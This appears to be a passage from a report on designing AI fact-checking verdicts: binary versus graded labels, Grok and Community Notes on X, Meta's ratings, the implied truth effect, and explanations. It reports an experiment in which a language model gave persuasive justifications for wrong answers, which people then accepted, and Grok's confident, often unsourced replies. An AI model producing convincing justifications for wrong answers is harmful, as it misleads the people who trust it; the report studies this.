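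The second cockpit experiment also does not fit the simple cry wolf story. It used a lower threshold, which produced four false alarms for every miss, yet its pilots detected conflicts more accurately and did better on the cursor task. Their alerts were still right about 70% of the time, so they had less reason to ignore them than people in the Berlin plant did. But in the four experiments in Colcombe's dissertation, which used a similar display, higher false alarm rates made people worse at their other tasks, and graded alerts did not make up for it.

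Checking can also remove the advantage of a graded alarm. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no benefit of graded over binary alarms after making checking more demanding. This is surprising because knowing which alerts to check should help more when each check is demanding.

People often combine an automated aid's judgement with their own much less well than they could. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether a different display could help, and found that the format made no difference to how much people depended on the aid.

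*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment in which people detected forbidden items less well with graded messages than with binary ones when the system was right 90% of the time. There was no significant difference at 70% or 80%. The experiment had only 18 valid datasets, six for each level of reliability, so one or two confused participants could have produced the difference at 90%.

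Graded alerts had their clearest advantage when people had no other information. They improved accuracy less when people could inspect a container, a traffic display or an X-ray image themselves. A reader who knows nothing about a health claim is closer to the first situation, but opening the evidence moves a reader closer to the second.

### From containers to posts

People probably also merge levels when they read fact-checks. Readers who see seven grades of "likely false" still have to decide whether to believe or share a post, and they may merge the grades into two or three. A top grade is also useful only if it is clearly more reliable than the plain "False" it replaces, a standard the cockpit alert did not meet.

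Readers would find it much harder than the plant workers did to learn what the grades mean. The plant workers practised with a buzzer, and in several of the experiments they also saw the system's true record before the main task. Social media users rarely find out whether a verdict was right. Without such feedback, Lu and colleagues' participants followed a weak model about as readily as a strong one.

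Like a plain "False", the top grade would be less reliable on a feed with few false posts. In the Berlin plant, where 30% of the containers were faulty, the top alarm was right 88% of the time. If only 3% had been faulty, it would have been right about a third of the time.

A worker also has to respond to every alert and loses points for a wrong decision, while a reader can scroll past a verdict without penalty. This makes readers' behaviour harder to interpret. A worker who leaves a container alone has rejected the alarm, but someone who doesn't share a flagged post may never have intended to share it. The absence of an alert also means something different, because a green light shows that the system has inspected the container, while an unlabelled post may be one that no tool has checked.

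Finally, participants in the alarm experiments had no opinion about the molecular weight in a container before the light came on, whereas readers often have an opinion about a post before they see the verdict, sometimes based on good evidence. A neighbour who has seen workmen on the roof of Eastmere library knows something the fact-checker may not, and she should give a weak verdict less weight than a stranger would. Other readers may dismiss any verdict they dislike, and a mild grade could make that easier. The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because their participants had no reason to want a container to be faulty.

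## Which format suits which tool, and what should accompany it?

A tool that labels posts in a feed can leave a post unlabelled when its confidence is low, but a chatbot has to reply to whatever a user pastes into it. This distinction is a better guide to choosing a format than the small differences in trust that experiments have found between formats.

### What tools show in 2026

Users of X can tag Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 posts that called on Grok and found that people mainly use it to obtain or verify information. Grok replies in ordinary text, so it can express any degree of doubt. *Fact-check?* sampled requests from January and February 2026 and used another language model to classify the replies. Of 24,439 questioned posts, Grok called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed,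 and it declined to judge 2.1%. X warns on its help page that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information". This warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt.

X also has Community Notes, short texts that contributors write about posts they consider misleading. X displays a note once enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful. Indicator, a news outlet, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

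Meta has replaced professional fact-checks with a similar system in the United States. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, notes can have up to 500 characters, include a link to a source, and don't affect how widely a post can spread. In other countries, professional fact-checkers still choose from the six ratings listed in Meta's *How fact-checking works*.

Some research prototypes for newsrooms show an explicit machine verdict. RealTiCheck labels claims "supported" or "unsupported". *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a dashboard that puts an AI's truthfulness rating beside the article and its source. The browser extension in the FYI study paired its automatic check with tools for testing the result by hand.

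| Tool | What people see | Type of verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | A written reply | Graded in words, can be unsure |
| Community Notes on X | A note under some posts, or nothing | No formal verdict, and only for posts considered misleading |
| Meta's Community Notes in the US | A note with a source, or nothing | No formal verdict |
| Meta's fact-checks elsewhere | "False", "altered", "partly false", "missing context", "satire" or "true" | Graded, with no unsure verdict |
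| RealTiCheck (prototype) | "Supported" or "unsupported" | Binary |
| Schmitt and colleagues' dashboard (prototype) | A truthfulness rating | Graded |

Under Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, posts rated "false", "altered" or "partly false" may also reach fewer people. Posts rated "missing context" generally get a label but keep their reach, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. In many countries, Meta also uses software to predict which posts are misinformation, and may temporarily show those posts lower in the feed before anyone has reviewed them. Users never see that prediction, so they can't decide whether to trust it.

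### What each format gains and gives up

Readers take in a one-word verdict fastest, and reading extra information takes more effort. In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) compared a bare true/false label with five more detailed displays, such as charts of suspicious words and excerpts from other articles. They had to cut the number of news items from 24 to 12 because reading the explanations tired people out. Only one of the five displays, a chart, significantly raised agreement with the verdicts, from 3.24 to 3.49 on a four-point scale, and none changed what people wanted to share. With 30 people per display, the experiment could have missed modest benefits. One participant proposed a small, eye-catching label with a link, so that only readers who want to know more would need to read further.

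A blunt label also corrects plain falsehoods a little better, as "Rated false" did compared with "Disputed", but it treats mixed claims unfairly. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* has separate ratings for two kinds of mixed claim. "Partly false" covers a list of claims of which some are true, while "missing context" covers content that implies something false without stating it, such as a misleadingly short clip.

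People may not read a mixed verdict the way its author intended. For *Fact-check?*, two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies into "true", "false", "mixed" and "declined", and agreed on 84. When both read a reply as either true or false, they agreed on which one 99% of the time, so most of the disagreement was over whether a reply was mixed. A chatbot could reduce this confusion by stating which part of a claim is true and which is false.

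Designers need a lot of data to justify showing percentages. To show that claims scored around 65% are true 65% of the time, give or take 5 points, they need about 350 claims with scores in that range and known answers. For a margin of 1 point, they need about 8,700. RealTiCheck's test on fresh news had only 174 claims across all scores. A tool with so little evidence has no basis for distinguishing 62% from 65% and would do better to round to the nearest ten.

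Finally, a tool that answers more often will usually have weaker grounds for some of its answers. Community Notes are cautious, and in the sample from *Fact-check?*, only 3.3% of the questioned posts on X carried a visible note. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a note, but only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no support. When the researchers checked a sample of the posts with another AI system that searches the web, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it couldn't resolve. Agreement between two AI systems doesn't prove that either is accurate, but this much disagreement suggests that Grok could reasonably decline more than 2% of the time.

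The notes' caution also has a drawback. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the American think tank R Street Institute, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones between September 2025 and March 2026. Most of the others never got enough ratings for a decision. A missing note therefore usually means the question is unsettled, but readers may interpret it differently.

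### When a missing label looks like approval

If a platform puts warnings on some false posts, readers may assume it has checked the rest and found them accurate. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines, and one group saw "Disputed" tags on half of the false ones. The tags lowered belief in those headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in the untagged headlines, both true and false, by 0.011. Clayton and colleagues' less precise experiment had not detected such a rise.

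In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. A red "FALSE" stamp marked three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true ones.

| Labels in use | False, stamped | False, unstamped | True, stamped | True, unstamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.8% | | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" only | 16.1% | 36.2% | | 44.5% |
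| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 13.7% | 26.9% | 46.0% | 35.2% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, people became more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Participants had been told that unstamped headlines included unchecked ones, but 38.3% of this group still thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check. Adding "TRUE" stamps cut that figure to 16.0% and removed the implied truth effect, though people also became less willing to share unchecked true headlines. Averaged over all headlines, the gap between sharing true and false ones was 11 percentage points without stamps, 23 with "FALSE" alone and 26 with both.

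Whether warnings reduce overall belief in false posts depends on how many of those posts carry one. Given the effects in the first experiment, tagging fewer than about 26% of false headlines would raise average belief in them. For sharing, the threshold in the second experiment is 32%. Both figures hold only if the implied truth effect stays the same size as coverage falls. Pennycook and colleagues doubt that it would, because people may learn that most posts go unchecked.

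The threshold for labelling determines what a missing label means. Suppose half of 1,000 posts are false, and the checker from an earlier example flags 80% of the false posts and 20% of the true ones. A stricter threshold might flag 40% of the false posts and 2% of the true ones. The last row shows the original threshold when the tool can check only a tenth of the posts.

| Setting | Labelled posts that are false | False posts that get a label | Unlabelled posts that are true |
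|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, all posts checked | 400 of 500 (80%) | 80% | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| High threshold, all posts checked | 200 of 210 (95%) | 40% | 490 of 790 (62%) |
| Low threshold, a tenth checked | 40 of 50 (80%) | 8% | 490 of 950 (52%) |

When the tool checks every post and uses the low threshold, the absence of a label raises a post's chance of being true from 50% to 80%, so readers should trust unlabelled posts much more. A stricter threshold makes the labels more reliable but a missing label less reassuring. When the tool checks only a tenth of the posts, a missing label gives readers almost no reason to trust a post more.

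A reader who knew these figures and reasoned correctly wouldn't be misled on average. Even in the last row, she would, on average, raise her estimate of the chance that a false post is false from 50% to 51%. Warnings do more harm than good when readers think the tool checks much more than it does. In the last row, someone who believed the tool had checked every post would give an unlabelled post an 80% chance of being true, when the right figure is 52%.

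A graded label can reduce the problem, because designers can use the low threshold without calling 100 true posts "False". They could also mark posts as "checked, no problem found" or "not checked". X does neither. It displays only notes that call a post misleading, and R Street Institute found that AI writers can't submit any other kind. Contributors still wrote 2,981 notes in support of posts in the *Fact-check?* sample, none of which could appear. Among the questioned posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true, so people who ask for a check could often benefit from a confirmation. X has said it plans to make supportive notes eligible for display.

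### What explanations and evidence add

An explanation can make people like a fact-checker more without helping them catch its mistakes. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment on trust in which 291 American adults saw social media posts that either an AI or a human fact-checker had marked false. The fact-checker cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no explanation.

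Penn State's summary of the experiment, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, reports that people trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. Two stereotypes about machines offset each other: that they are objective and precise, and that they lack human judgement. People understood explanations based on evidence better than those based on wording, but evidence also more often reminded them of what machines supposedly lack, apparently because they thought of weighing sources as a human skill. Participants preferred some explanation to none. The experiment measured trust in "false" labels, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation helps people spot a wrong label.

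Schmitt and colleagues compared three versions of their dashboard with 406 crowdworkers and journalists. One showed only the AI's rating, another added highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third added a written explanation. Both additions made the system seem more useful and easier to understand. About 20% of people who saw only the rating asked for more explanation of how the AI had reached it, compared with 10% and 8% in the other groups.

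The effect on accuracy is less clear. People given written explanations had the highest median accuracy but also the widest spread, and the paper reports no significance test. Human experts wrote the explanations, which were probably better than many that a model would produce. The team's 2024 and 2025 papers also probably describe the same experiment, so they may not be independent evidence. The 2024 paper had 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, and their total, 433, also appears in the 2025 paper.

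To measure what people do when an AI is wrong, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants could consult the whole article, three passages that a search program had picked from it, or an explanation by a language model. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers below are calculated from the published averages.

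| What people could consult | Seconds per answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Trust in the AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 91% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33 | 84% | 19% | 4.3 |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% | 5.4 |

People shown the model's explanation were fastest and trusted the AI most, but they accepted more than half of its wrong answers. People shown the passages caught about four in five wrong answers, though they also rejected more right ones. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people were significantly more accurate with the whole article than with the explanation.

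The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, even a wrong one, although it sometimes objected. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An explanation from a model not told to defend the answer might do less damage. Irons and colleagues also mention earlier work in which presenting arguments for and against a claim reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

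The choice also depends on how accurate the AI is. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at these rates, those with the explanation would judge more answers correctly than those with the article once the AI was right more than about 82% of the time. They would still be poor at catching the AI's errors, which is a human reviewer's job in a newsroom. This task was also easier than checking a rumour, because the article settled every question. A public claim may have no such source, and retrieved passages can be outdated or wrong.

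### The best case for each format

A plain "False" works best when the tool can choose its claims. If designers use it only for claims with at least a 95% chance of being false, a percentage would only range from 95% to 100%. Readers would hardly notice differences that small, since they responded only weakly to much larger ones in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. A one-word label is also quick to read, and nobody will mistake it for the share of a post that is false, as people do with percentages. The Berlin alarm experiments also support this approach, because workers were best at telling faulty containers from good ones when they had a strict binary alarm. However, many false posts go unlabelled, so the platform should also show which posts it has checked.

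A graded verdict suits a tool that has to answer every question. Grok gets hard claims as well as easy ones, and forcing its "mixed" answers into "true" or "false" would mislead people about a fifth of the posts they ask about. A percentage also lets each user set a threshold, as the newsletter editor did. Professionals stand to gain the most because they use a tool repeatedly and can find out when it was wrong, as the alarm operators did during practice.

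### One claim on three screens

A new post appears in Eastmere: "Library shut last week and it's never reopening." The council has removed its notice about a spring reopening, and a councillor has told the newspaper that there may not be enough money for the roof. The tool estimates a 95% chance that the library shut last week and, if it did, a 40% chance that it will never reopen. The chance that the whole post is true is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%, so the post is 62% likely to be false.

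| Screen | What to show |
|---|---|
| Feed label | "The library is closed. It isn't clear whether it will reopen." A link leads to the evidence. |
| Detail view | "Shut last week: true (95%)" and "Never reopening: unsure (40% likely to be true)", each with dated passages from the sources |
| Journalist's triage screen | "62% likely to be false", both separate scores, the time of the last search, the tool's past record at that score, and a ranking by how much a check would help |

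"False" would be a poor label for the feed. A neighbour who gives the post a 60% chance of being true has an expected Brier score of 0.28, which would worsen to 0.38 if she fully accepted "False" and improve to 0.24 if she accepted the tool's 38%. Many readers move only part of the way towards a verdict, so some would end up near 38% by accident. But the label would also contradict the fact that the library is closed, which anyone can see by walking past.

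Showing no label would avoid that mistake but might look like approval. The implied truth experiments support showing something, although they tested stamps on headlines rather than notes like this one. The note's wording is mostly a matter of judgement, as is the choice to leave out the percentage. The note starts with the established fact because ChatGPT's unsure answers may have misled readers by opening with a possibility. It leaves out the percentage because readers respond weakly to numbers and are confused about what they mean.

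In the detail view, separate verdicts keep readers from doubting the closure just because the reopening is uncertain. This is again a judgement, since none of the experiments on verdict formats compared separate verdicts with a single one. The view omits the overall 62% because it would hide that one part is nearly certain. Experiments with intelligence reports support printing the number beside the word "unsure". Designers should also add a short line explaining the number, but only if they have checked that it is accurate: "About 40 in 100 claims with this score turn out to be true."

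The passages come before any summary by the model, because people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues caught more errors with passages. They should include the councillor's remark and the deleted notice, each with its date, so that readers see evidence on both sides. If the model adds a summary, it should explain why the question is open rather than argue for an answer.

The journalist's screen, by contrast, is meant to help her decide what to check first. Putting the claims most likely to be false at the top would waste her time. Suppose she has the newsletter editor's costs from earlier (3 for sharing a false post and 7 for withholding a true one). Without a check, she does best to share the library post, which is 62% likely to be false, at an expected cost of 1.86. She does best to withhold a post that is 95% likely to be false, at an expected cost of 0.35. A check that settles the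 question removes the expected cost, so it is worth about five times as much for the library post. The screen can multiply the value of each check by the number of people who have seen the post. The newsroom sets the costs by its own judgement, and the ranking is calculated from them.

She can see from the separate scores that nearly all the doubt concerns the reopening, so she knows to ring the council about its budget. She then records what she learns, and the screen updates the tool's record for posts with similar scores. The alarm experiments suggest that people use grades well after this kind of feedback, but no one has tested this with journalists and fact-checking scores. If a newsroom resolved ten claims in the same score range each working day, it would need about seven weeks to reach the 350 required to estimate the tool's record to within 5 points.
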